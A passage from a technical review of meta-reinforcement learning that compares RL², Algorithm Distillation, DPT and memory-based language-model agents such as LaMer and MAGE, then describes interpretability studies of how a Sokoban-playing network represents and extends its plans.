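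Akam and colleagues also found that the standard analysis can make an ordinary model-free learner look partly model-based. Rewards after common transitions, and failures after rare ones, mostly follow good choices, which an experienced learner was already inclined to repeat. But a model-free learner would still show a general tendency to repeat rewarded actions, so this flaw is unlikely to explain the behaviour of Wang and colleagues' network, which they describe as perfectly model-based.

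A network that tracks k still learns from rewards, so none of this is evidence against learned reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that the network learns within a task, but weak evidence that it plans.

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with animals. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, trained 18 mice on a similar task and recorded more than 180,000 trials. From the choices alone, they couldn't tell whether the mice were model-based learners or inferred a hidden state and followed a habit, but dopamine recordings supported the second explanation. After a reward at one port, the dopamine response was lower if the mouse reached the other port on the next trial. A learner that infers one hidden state lowers its estimate of the second port's value when the first is rewarded, while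 a standard model-based learner values each port separately.

A small table of habits is a less plausible explanation for success in some tasks. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gave a recurrent network five variables, one of them hidden, with new, randomly chosen causal links in each task. The network had four steps to gather data. It was then shown which variable an outside intervention would set to −5, and had to pick the variable that would end up highest. On 408 sets of links whose structures were left out of training, a network that chose what to observe earned more than any policy could by using correlations alone. The network had therefore learned to draw some causal conclusions from new data, although we can't tell from its score what calculation it performed.

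### Transformers that imitate learning

With transformers, researchers found that a network can acquire a learning procedure without any outer training on reward. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything that happened, from the first clumsy episodes to the last skilled ones. They then trained a transformer to predict each action in these records from the history before it:

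L(θ) = −Σ log P(aₜ | earlier observations, actions and rewards, xₜ; θ)

The sum covers every step of every record. Later actions in a record are better than earlier ones, so the transformer must infer how the policy improves to predict actions accurately. In a new task, the transformer's context starts empty and fills with its own experience.

One of the test environments, Dark Room, is a 9×9 grid with an invisible goal. The agent observes only its own position and gets a reward when it is on the goal. After training on 2,000 learning histories, the transformer improved over successive episodes on new goals. It matched a network trained with the RL² recipe in Dark Room and its variants, and came within 13% of an RL² network in a water maze with image observations. A transformer that Laskin and colleagues trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve, so the learning histories were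 essential. Near-optimal learning also required a context of two to four episodes.

The transformer learned faster than the algorithm it imitated, partly because Laskin and colleagues left most of the algorithm's learning history out of the training data. When they kept only every tenth episode, each episode improved much more on the one before, and the transformer learned to improve in larger steps. Full learning histories can run to millions of steps, however, and a transformer's computation grows with the square of the sequence length. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) therefore replaces the transformer with Mamba, an architecture designed for long sequences.

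### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without using learning histories. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) receives a current state and a set of past interactions from a task, which may come from random behaviour, and learns to predict the best action in that state. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) places this method in a general framework, in which one algorithm collects the history and an expert labels the actions. In Algorithm Distillation, by contrast, the algorithm that produced the history also supplies the actions to predict.

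On five-armed bandits, DPT performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling, though nothing in its training had rewarded exploration. Lee and colleagues also tested it in a 10×10 Dark Room, on 20 goals held out of training. When they gave it records of random behaviour with an average return of 1.1, it achieved an average return of 61.5. When it had to collect its own data, it learned faster than Algorithm Distillation and reached a higher return than an RL² network. DPT has an advantage in this comparison because its training data are labelled with the right actions. However, it did almost as well when the labels came from agents that had learned each training task by ordinary reinforcement learning.

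DPT explores because it samples from its own uncertain predictions. Lee and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, it performs posterior sampling, which means it draws one possible task at random, in proportion to its current belief, and acts as if that task were the real one. In the two-armed bandit, with a belief of 0.9 that left is good, a posterior sampler pulls left nine times out of ten, whereas the optimal player always pulls left.

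This kind of exploration misses actions that are informative but never optimal. In Wang and colleagues' eleven-armed bandit, the informative arm is never the best arm, so it never appears as a label. A perfectly trained DPT would never pull it, and its expected total reward would be 11 instead of 20.55. The last column of the table below gives a measured result for the RL² recipe and predictions from the training objective for the other two methods.

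| Method | Outer training favours | Exploration comes from | First pull with eleven arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² recipe | High total reward over a task | Its effect on later reward | Informative arm |
| Algorithm Distillation | Predicting the next action in a learning history | The algorithm it imitates | Same as that algorithm |
| DPT | Predicting the best action | Uncertainty about the best action | One of the ten other arms |

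### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind applied the reward-based method on a much larger scale. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its Adaptive Agent, AdA, which acts in a generated space of 3D worlds and games called XLand 2.0. Depending on the task, the agent may need to experiment, use tools or divide work with another player. Each task runs for one or more trials, and the agent keeps its memory when the world resets between them. AdA uses a large attention-based memory in place of RL²'s hidden state. A curriculum selects the training tasks, and distillation, in which one network learns from another, makes it possible to train larger agents.

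AdA suggests that networks can be trained to learn new tasks with fixed weights in varied worlds where the agent has to experiment, as well as in bandits. DeepMind trained it with a model-based algorithm, so it is not evidence of what model-free training produces. AdA is still the main reference point for this approach, leaving aside language-model agents, which can also use written instructions and notes. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the field from earlier methods such as RL² to AdA.

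### Recognising a task or learning it

Improvement with fixed weights shows that past rewards affect a network's later choices. But the network may only be recognising a familiar task, as the best player of the two-armed bandit does. If training on 80 goals in Dark Room left the network with a stored route to each, it could wander until a reward revealed the current goal, then follow the stored route. Its rewards would jump after the first success, just as they would if it were learning the task.

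Lee and colleagues' theorem describes an ideal recogniser of this kind, because posterior sampling uses a probability distribution over the tasks that training could produce. They also bound how much less reward DPT earns than the best policy. The bound is proportional to a number C, which limits how much more common any task may be in testing than in training. If a test task could never have occurred in training, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing.

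DPT did better than a network that could only recognise the 80 training goals. For such a network, a reward at any other position would be inconsistent with every task it had learned, yet DPT reached the 20 new goals. It must have learned something about positions in general. But the training goals covered four fifths of the room, so most new goals were probably next to training goals.

Tests on new combinations have a similar problem. Laskin and colleagues used a version of Dark Room in which the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and door can each be in 81 positions, which makes 6,561 possible tasks, and training included fewer than 2,000 of them. The transformer was close to optimal on test tasks that were mostly new. But each key position and each door position would appear about 25 times in 2,000 tasks, so a network could succeed by recognising the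 two positions separately.

Wang and colleagues tested networks on a task based on the psychologist Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys. The network sees two images, one of which brings a reward throughout the task. With the best settings, 43% of training runs produced networks that always chose the rewarded image from the second trial on, even when the images had never appeared in training. These networks could not have recognised the images, so they must have stored something new about them. But they only had to learn a single bit, which image was rewarded, because they already had the rule that one image is good and the other bad.

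Testing a network under different rules shows which regularities it relies on. Wang and colleagues trained some networks on bandits in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. These networks also did well when the probabilities were p and 1 − p, where p could be anything from 0 to 1. The count k would explain this, since a win on the left is evidence for the left arm whatever the value of p. When the two probabilities were independent, so that a loss on one arm no longer meant that the other was good, these networks did worse than networks trained on independent arms.

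Laskin and colleagues tested a sharper change with ten-armed bandits. The odd-numbered arms were more rewarding in 95% of training tasks, but the even-numbered arms were in 95% of test tasks. Networks trained with RL² did well on the training odds but failed on the reversed ones, and using a transformer instead of a recurrent network generally didn't help. A network trained by Algorithm Distillation to imitate UCB, a general algorithm designed by people, did nearly as well as UCB itself. Training on reward encourages networks to neglect arms that are rarely rewarding, while UCB tries every arm whatever the odds.

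## Language-model agents that keep memory between attempts

A language model with fixed weights can also get better at a task from one attempt to the next, and its memory may be ordinary text. An agent built on such a model might fail, write down what went wrong, and read the note before trying again. People can read the note too, but it is still hard to tell whether the agent learned from its reward, because the model already has a lot of information about most tasks from its training and may improve for other reasons.

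### Text as a medium for learning

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass. Each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so one pass can affect another long afterwards. A saved note extends this effect beyond the context window and into later episodes. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) describes the process as a loop. At step t, the agent has an observation oₜ and a memory Mₜ. It reads a relevant extract mₜ, acts, and adds a new entry:

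aₜ ~ π(oₜ, mₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + a summary of (oₜ, aₜ)

In some agents, the surrounding program records everything and gives the model the record. The agents in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), for example, keep the full transcript of all earlier episodes in the context window. The model can influence this transcript only through its actions, whereas a model that writes its own notes also chooses what to keep. In the two-armed bandit, it could write "left is ahead by 2", which is the count k, instead of keeping a long log. Outer training can then reward useful notes as well as good actions.

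The disadvantage is that mistakes can last. If the agent writes "right is ahead" and discards the log, it can't check the note. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, error reproduction, in which an error in stored experience reappears in a lesson the agent writes later. It proposes keeping the original records and writing fresh lessons from them for each task.

### Where the learning rule comes from

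An agent can improve over several attempts even if its network contains no learning algorithm, because the surrounding program may supply one. In *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026), a program turns feedback into a numerical credit for each action and uses the credits to guide a frozen model's later choices. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses a fixed schedule to shift an agent from exploring to exploiting what it has found.

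The model might also follow a strategy described in its training text, which probably includes many explanations of UCB and Thompson sampling. With this in mind, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, wrote some prompts that presented a bandit problem as a choice of which advertisement to show, since bandit algorithms are common in advertising. A model that responds by applying UCB carries out a learning rule, but it learned the rule from descriptions, much as a person might from a textbook.

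Finally, outer training on reward may have taught the network to learn from its own attempts, as in RL². To test this, researchers can compare models with different training while keeping the program and prompts the same. If only the model trained over repeated attempts improves from one attempt to the next, the program and the textbook knowledge can't explain the difference.

### How well language models explore

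Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without extra training. In their main bandit, the best of five arms gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The models often stopped trying the best arm. GPT-4 with a basic prompt permanently abandoned it in more than 60% of 20 runs, each 500 pulls long.

A greedy player, which tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average, has the same weakness. If the best arm loses its first pull and any other arm wins, the player never returns to the best arm, because that arm's average stays at 0 while the winner's stays above 0. The chance of this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or about 35%.

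Only one of the set-ups that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried explored well. It gave GPT-4 a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a table of each arm's average reward, which a program calculated. Over 200 pulls, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling. Without the table, GPT-4 had to work from the raw history and failed, so the program was doing an essential part of the learning.

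Some models from 2026 still explore poorly. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave arms names that either hinted at the best choice or pointed away from it. The table shows results for three arms after nine turns. Regret measures the reward lost by not choosing the best arm, so 0 is perfect.

| Model | Regret, helpful names | Regret, misleading names | Arms tried, misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00 | 0.79 | 1.7 |
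| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.04 | 0.79 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.13 | 0.27 | 2.9 |

Qwen and OLMo did well only when the names revealed the answer. Gemini tried nearly every arm and mostly overcame the misleading names, which is good evidence that it used the rewards. It explored less thoroughly with five arms, trying only three on average when the names were helpful. None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, so the results don't show how well frontier models explore.

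### LaMer: training over several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model to explore. Their method, LaMer, gives the model up to three attempts at a task, always from the same starting position. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next try. By default, its next prompt includes both the earlier attempts and the reflections. If Gₙ is the return from attempt n, outer training maximises

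J(θ) = E[G₁ + βG₂ + β²G₃]

The discount β is usually 0.6, so early exploration can earn reward later, as in RL². Training also credits each reflection with the reward from the next attempt, so the model learns to write useful reflections.

Jiang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with four billion parameters. The tasks included Sokoban with two boxes on a 6×6 grid, MineSweeper with three hidden mines, and Webshop, a simulated online store. They compared LaMer with several prompting methods and four ordinary reinforcement learning methods, the strongest of which was GiGPO. LaMer and GiGPO used the same number of attempts per training update, but LaMer took about twice as long to train because its attempts had to run in sequence. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts. Reflexion is a prompting method in which the untrained model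 writes reflections.

| Task | Reflexion | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.4, 9.8, 12.1 | 41.6, 43.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 52.0, 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 5.5, 7.2, 9.8 | 52.0, 54.9, 55.1 | 44.1, 66.4, 74.4 |
| Webshop | 2.7, 3.3, 3.5 | 73.4, 74.6, 75.2 | 67.8, 84.4, 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, LaMer did worse than GiGPO on the first attempt but overtook it on the second. LaMer's objective rewards this pattern. If solving a MineSweeper board is worth 1, GiGPO scores about 0.54 on that objective (0.520 + 0.6 × 0.029 + 0.36 × 0.002) and LaMer scores about 0.60 (0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080).

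Neither writing reflections nor ordinary training on the game produced gains like LaMer's over successive attempts, so training over several attempts must have changed something in the weights. But that change may not be a learning algorithm. A model also solves more tasks in three tries if it tries something different each time, and LaMer's attempts were more varied than GiGPO's. A model with an independent 44.1% chance of success on each MineSweeper attempt would solve 82.5% of boards within three attempts, more than LaMer did. Independent attempts would solve fewer boards in practice because some boards are harder than others, but the success rates alone can't rule out that LaMer's gains came from varied attempts.

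Experiments that changed what the memory contained give better evidence that LaMer's model used it. Jiang and colleagues trained versions that kept only the earlier attempts, only the reflections, or both. In Sokoban, the version with only earlier attempts solved 34.8% of puzzles within three attempts, compared with 56.4% for reflections alone and 55.9% for both. Reflections alone also gave the best results in MineSweeper and Webshop, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. Still, a useful note may contain a fact rather than a lesson from reward. In MineSweeper, an agent that hits a mine can record the mine's position and avoid it when the same board restarts.

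Jiang and colleagues also tested unfamiliar tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained models on four kinds of chores and tested them on two others, which were cooling an object before putting it somewhere and placing two objects. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the cooling tasks and 50.2% of the two-object tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The new chores shared many steps with the old ones, since cooling an object is much like heating it. The results show that LaMer generalised to related tasks, but not that it could learn entirely new ones.

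*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents in a similar way, over successive attempts, and reports relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3% across eight benchmarks. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) has a harder goal. It trains one model to read another's attempts and write advice for future tasks that neither has seen, so the advice has to be more general than a saved solution. In two environments, the trained adviser did better than an untrained one on most new families of tasks.

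### MAGE: rewarding the final attempt

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, changed the objective so that early failures matter less. Their method, also called MAGE, rewards each attempt for its improvement on the one before. If Rₙ is the reward from attempt n, the total over three attempts is

R₁ + (R₂ − R₁) + (R₃ − R₂) = R₃

Only the final reward remains, so the agent can use the first two attempts to gather information. In practice the earlier rewards don't cancel completely, because training also discounts later attempts.

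MAGE also trains agents to play against others. In tic-tac-toe, its opponents included a tree-search program, players with favourite patterns and a random player. In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, they ranged from cautious to aggressive. The agent faced one opponent for a series of games without being told the opponent's type. Yang and colleagues compared rewards separately for each opponent, so that an easy opponent wouldn't make the agent's moves look better than they were.

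They again used Qwen3-4B with three attempts in training, but let it reason at greater length. The table shows final success rates in percent, including those from their own run of LaMer.

| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Webshop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |

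The LaMer figures differ from those Jiang and colleagues reported, so scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Kuhn poker hardly distinguishes the methods, since even an untrained model reached 64.8%. MAGE's clearest advantage is in Webshop, where its success rate rose from 66.4% on the first attempt to 100% by the fifth. However, Yang and colleagues' main measure counts a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so a score can't fall with more attempts.

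Yang and colleagues also tested MAGE against opponents it hadn't met in training. MAGE's draw rate against a much stronger tic-tac-toe program rose from 81.2% to 100%. But a fixed player with perfect strategy would also draw every game, without learning anything about its opponent. A near-optimal poker opponent likewise leaves little to exploit. Unfamiliar opponents with obvious weaknesses would better test whether the agent can learn to exploit them.

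### Erasing and falsifying the memory

Researchers can test more directly what an agent learns from its memory by changing the memory between attempts. In the two-armed bandit, if someone reversed every recorded reward, a Bayesian player would choose the bad arm. Its average reward would fall towards 0.1, well below the 0.5 earned by a player who ignores rewards. Reversing the rewards would not affect an agent that reuses stored answers regardless of their rewards.

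| Change | An agent that learns from reward | An agent that only reuses stored answers |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the memory | Loses its gains | Loses its gains |
| Keep the attempts but reverse their rewards | Gets worse | Changes little |
| Change which actions earn reward | Gets worse, then recovers | Stays worse |
| Give it a task that no stored answer fits | Improves with experience | Doesn't improve |

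Erasing the memory shows only that the agent needs it. Copying the attempt with the highest reward counts as a simple form of learning from reward, because the agent has to use the rewards to choose which attempt to copy.

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave GPT-4.1 the same problem, along with its earlier answers and the scores they had received as rewards. In one version, the program alternately told the model to try something new and to build on its best answers. This version solved 90% of problems within 50 attempts in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. The model solved 84% when it chose for itself whether to explore, so the program's schedule explains little of the success. With Reflexion, it solved 44%. Across their tasks, performance fell when they set all the rewards to zero or left them out.

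In the Game of 24, the scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, so they added no outside information. To avoid this problem, another experiment asked a model to reproduce the abstracts of scientific papers and scored each attempt by its overlap with the real abstract. The papers were published after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while repeated sampling and Reflexion soon levelled off, which is strong evidence that it learned from the scores.

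Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They also gave models their earlier attempts and rewards, but in some versions they reversed the rewards, replaced them with random ones or removed them. On two sets of programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, Qwen3.5-9B improved almost as much with false rewards as with true ones. The model did better in all these versions than it did without memory.

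They then tested six models on programming problems, using the same stored attempts with different rewards. In 213 of the 360 combinations of model and problem, memory with true rewards did not help. In another 133, memory helped, but false rewards worked at least as well as true ones. True rewards worked best in only 14. Ties counted against true rewards, so the 133 cases may include easy problems on which every version got the same score.

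Kwon and colleagues also measured how stored attempts affected what Qwen3.5-9B wrote. The model reproduced its worst stored attempt 0.7% of the time with no memory and 2.5% of the time when it could see the attempt and its low reward. Showing the reward shifted the model's choices in the right direction, but by at most about 14% as much as showing the attempt itself. Moving the best attempt to the end of the memory made the model reproduce it 13.2% of the time instead of 3.0%. On one set of programming problems, shuffling the lines of stored programs made no real difference, while using programs written for other problems halved the average score.

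The two sets of results may be compatible. A model that understands programming can often judge an attempt for itself, so ignoring a false reward may be sensible. When it tries to guess an unseen abstract, the score gives it information it can't get any other way. The same is true of a bandit with misleading names, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did fairly well. Tests of learning from reward are therefore most informative when prior knowledge doesn't help. Kwon and colleagues also didn't falsify the rewards behind written reflections, and they didn't test models with more than 100 billion parameters or models trained to learn over several attempts, such as LaMer's.

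Another test is to change which actions succeed. *From Player to Master* (2026) trained a model to write notes between games, crediting each note with the reward from the next game. When opponents changed strategy more often, the agent did worse because its notes went out of date, but it still did much better than an agent without memory. It would probably not have kept this advantage if it could only repeat old answers.

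### Saved notes in stronger models

In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the memories of agents built on models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some memories were step-by-step records of earlier attempts, and others were short written lessons. The researchers emptied the memories, scrambled them or replaced them with irrelevant text.

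The agents generally relied on the detailed records. In ALFWorld, shuffling the steps in records of earlier runs cut the success rate of a GPT-5.2 system from 75.4% to 47.0%. Changing the written lessons usually mattered much less. On a question-answering task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 53% with its original lessons and between 47% and 56% with altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro did about as well on web tasks when meaningless symbols replaced its lessons, even though it had no detailed records to use instead.

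One reason is that many lessons were too vague to help. Some were harmful. In one case, an agent had to find the refund for a cancelled order. One saved lesson was not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, so the agent reported the visible total and failed. Without the lesson, it opened the details, reported the shipping fee as well as the total, and succeeded.

LaMer's model, by contrast, did best with reflections alone. Its training rewarded reflections that helped on the next attempt, while Zhao and colleagues studied agents without such training. The tasks also differ, since LaMer's model reflects on the puzzle it is about to retry. Testing a LaMer model with altered reflections would show how much it depends on their content.

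Zhao and colleagues altered the content of memories but didn't falsify rewards. No published experiment appears to have reversed the rewards behind a frontier agent's saved notes and measured whether its later choices get worse, so it is unclear how much such agents learn from reward when they improve using notes.

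## Looking inside a network that plays Sokoban

A Sokoban agent's memory is a grid of numbers, so researchers have to work out what the numbers represent before they can find out what the agent computes while it stands still or walks in circles. In 2025, Bush and colleagues found that the memory of a DRC(3,3) agent contains a map of its future moves, which changes as the agent computes. Later that year, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues traced such maps to particular weights in another DRC(3,3) agent.

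### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps on boards with an 8×8 playing area, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. A push in Sokoban affects only neighbouring squares, so they guessed that the agent might store its plan as arrows on the board. They looked for two kinds of arrow:

- The approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square.
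- The push direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a square.

In both cases the possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could record it only after the episode ended.

Their smallest probe reads only the 32 numbers for a single square. For most squares the answer is "never", so a probe that always said "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score called F1. It combines precision P, the share of the probe's arrows that are correct, with recall R, the share of the real arrows that it finds:

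F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They also trained the same kinds of probe on the raw board. The table gives the range of scores across the four directions, using the agent's middle layer.

| Arrow | Squares the probe reads | Agent's activations | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach direction | 1 | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Approach direction | 3×3 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |
| Push direction | 1 | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
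| Push direction | 3×3 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |

A linear probe predicts future moves far better from the agent's activations than from the same part of the raw board. Letting the probe read a wider area helps a lot on the raw board but only a little on the activations, so the agent seems to store each arrow at its own square.

Bush and colleagues used the same method to reject another guess, that the agent stores a list of moves such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes read a whole layer and had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes, but their predictions were only a little better than those of probes that read the board. If the agent stores such a list, a linear probe can't read it.

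### How a plan develops

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, until they met. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search, and it can take much less work than searching from one end.

Some routes changed in ways that look like evaluation. In one level, the first map showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaced the short one. In other levels, the map showed two boxes going to the same target, then showed one of them going to a different target. The researchers designed these levels by hand, so the examples show what the agent can do but not how often it does it.

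For a more systematic test, the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. After each tick they compared the decoded map with what the agent later did, and the scores for both kinds of arrow rose as the ticks passed. Extra time also lets the agent solve more levels, which suggests that many of the changes to its plan are improvements. The rising scores alone could mean that the agent was just settling on a plan, good or bad.

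Bush and colleagues also tested the agent on levels with a corridor. One box stands next to a target at the mouth of the corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. They made 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths. To solve at least half of the levels at each length, the agent needed no thinking steps for length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

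That is about one extra step for every four squares, as we would expect if information spread along the corridor at a steady speed. A network that computed only distances could show the same delay. But the decoded maps also show the agent's planned path growing backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the path reaches the mouth, a plan to push the near box out of the way replaces the plan to push it onto its target. The extra time therefore seems to reflect a conflict between an immediate move and a later one.

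Bush and colleagues also changed some boards partway through an episode. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the map switched to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the map sometimes kept the old route, perhaps because the agent stops searching once a route is complete. The network planned box routes on boards with no agent, too. On some of these boards it later erased the whole plan, which the researchers couldn't explain.

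### Changing the plan

Decodable arrows could still be a by-product that the agent never uses. To test this, Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels with a short and a long path to the boxes, and 25 with a short and a long route for pushing one box. They rotated and reflected these to get 200 levels of each type. Without interference, the agent chose the short option.

The researchers then edited the agent's memory. At every step they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction where the long route starts, until the agent or box had moved past there. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

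| Layer edited | Agent takes long path | Same, random vectors | Box takes long route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors redirected the agent surprisingly often, and their success rates varied widely, so averages over only five vectors per test are rough. The evidence is strongest for box routes in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked, and weakest for box routes in layer 1.

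In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the map after four steps contains the long route, including squares that they hadn't edited. This suggests that the repeated "never" signals don't just block the short route one step at a time. When the researchers left out these signals, success fell sharply for the agent's paths but much less for box routes.

Bush and colleagues also made 200 similar corridor levels that the agent could not solve without thinking time. Adding an arrow that led the agent into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box aside, let it solve levels without this extra computation. In the middle layer, the agent's arrow worked well, but the box's arrow did no better than a random vector. In the last layer, the box's arrow worked much better than the agent's. They infer that the network detects conflicts between planned moves in or just after the middle layer, and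 then updates the box routes.

### Earlier in training and in other networks

If the agent uses these arrows to plan, they should appear in training around when it starts to benefit from thinking steps. Bush and colleagues tested versions of the agent saved every million steps of training, up to 50 million. The more accurately probes could read the arrows, the more additional levels the agent solved when given five thinking steps. This correlation is only modest support, because many abilities improve together early in training. Versions whose plans improved more during the thinking steps also gained more levels from them, which matches the prediction more closely.

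The researchers found similar arrows in a DRC with one layer and nine ticks per move, and in another with nine layers and one tick. They could also steer both agents. Thinking time let the nine-layer agent solve an extra 5.3% of medium levels, compared with 0.8% for the one-layer agent.

Bush and colleagues also examined a ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory between moves. Probes read its box arrows more and more accurately up to about the tenth block and its agent arrows up to about the sixteenth, as if the network first computed where the boxes should go and then how to push them there. Steering worked well in the first block, although probes read the arrows more accurately in later blocks. Bush and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a network can refine a plan within a single forward pass.

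Their results from another game, Mini PacMan, are less clear. The agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it, and swallowing a pill lets it eat the ghosts for a while. Probes found little sign of a map covering the rest of the episode, but they could partly predict which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a pill or an edible ghost, so the agent may plan as far as its next target instead of a fixed number of steps. Bush and colleagues reported no steering experiments in this game, so they haven't shown that these paths guide the agent.

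### How the weights extend a path

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the network whose pacing they had analysed earlier and found they could read its plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel stores one number per square. In a box-right channel, for example, a high value at a square means a box there will go right.

They labelled the channels by inspecting them. Twenty follow boxes, ten follow the agent and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark targets, eight represent the next move and 21 have no clear meaning. Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while long-term ones store later moves. When two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions, the later move stays in a long-term channel until the first box has gone through, and then transfers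 to a short-term one.

The network updates each channel with kernels, small grids of weights that combine the values at a square and its neighbours. In simplified form, a box-right channel R changes like this at the square in column x and row y, counting rows from the top:

R′(x, y) = kR(x, y) + aR(x − 1, y) + bR(x + 1, y) + tD(x, y − 1) + E(x, y) − cD(x, y)

D is the box-down channel, and k, a, b, t and c are positive weights. The first term keeps some of the old value. The second extends a route forwards, since a box pushed right from the square to the left arrives here and can continue. The third extends a route backwards from a later push. The fourth allows a turn, because a box pushed down from the square above also arrives here. E comes mainly from the picture of the board and is positive next to boxes and targets but negative at walls. The last term makes the two directions compete,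 so a strong plan to go down weakens a plan to go right from the same square.

The real network has several channels for each direction and more complicated updates, but Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that do each of these jobs. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so routes tend to turn only when they can't continue straight.

### A small example

Suppose that walls surround this board, # marks an inner wall, and the box B has to reach the target T:

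```
.  .  .  .  .
.  B  X  #  .
.  1  #  #  .
.  2  3  T  .
```

The box must go down from B and from square 1, then right from squares 2 and 3. Going right first leads to X, a dead end. An idealised version of the mechanism would find the route in four stages:

| Stage | Squares with a "down" arrow | Squares with a "right" arrow |
|---|---|---|
| The picture starts the routes | B | B, 3 |
| The kernels extend them | B, 1 | B, X, 2, 3 |
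| The wall beyond X weakens the dead end | B, 1 | B (weaker), 2, 3 |
| Down wins at the box | B, 1 | 2, 3 |

At first, the arrows at the box point both down and right, and an arrow at square 3 points right, towards the target. The downward route grows forwards from the box, the route through square 3 grows backwards from the target, and they meet at square 2.

Meanwhile, the rightward route from the box reaches X and would continue into the wall. The wall has a negative value in the box-right channel, and the kernel that extends routes backwards carries this value to X and then to B. That weakens the "right" arrow at the box, and competition from the "down" arrow removes it.

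The network also has to move the agent into position. Its agent channels copy the box route, shifted by one square, because the agent has to stand above a box to push it down. Other kernels extend a path from the agent to that square. The next-move channels then pick out the arrow at the agent's current position, which determines the action.

### Testing the mechanism

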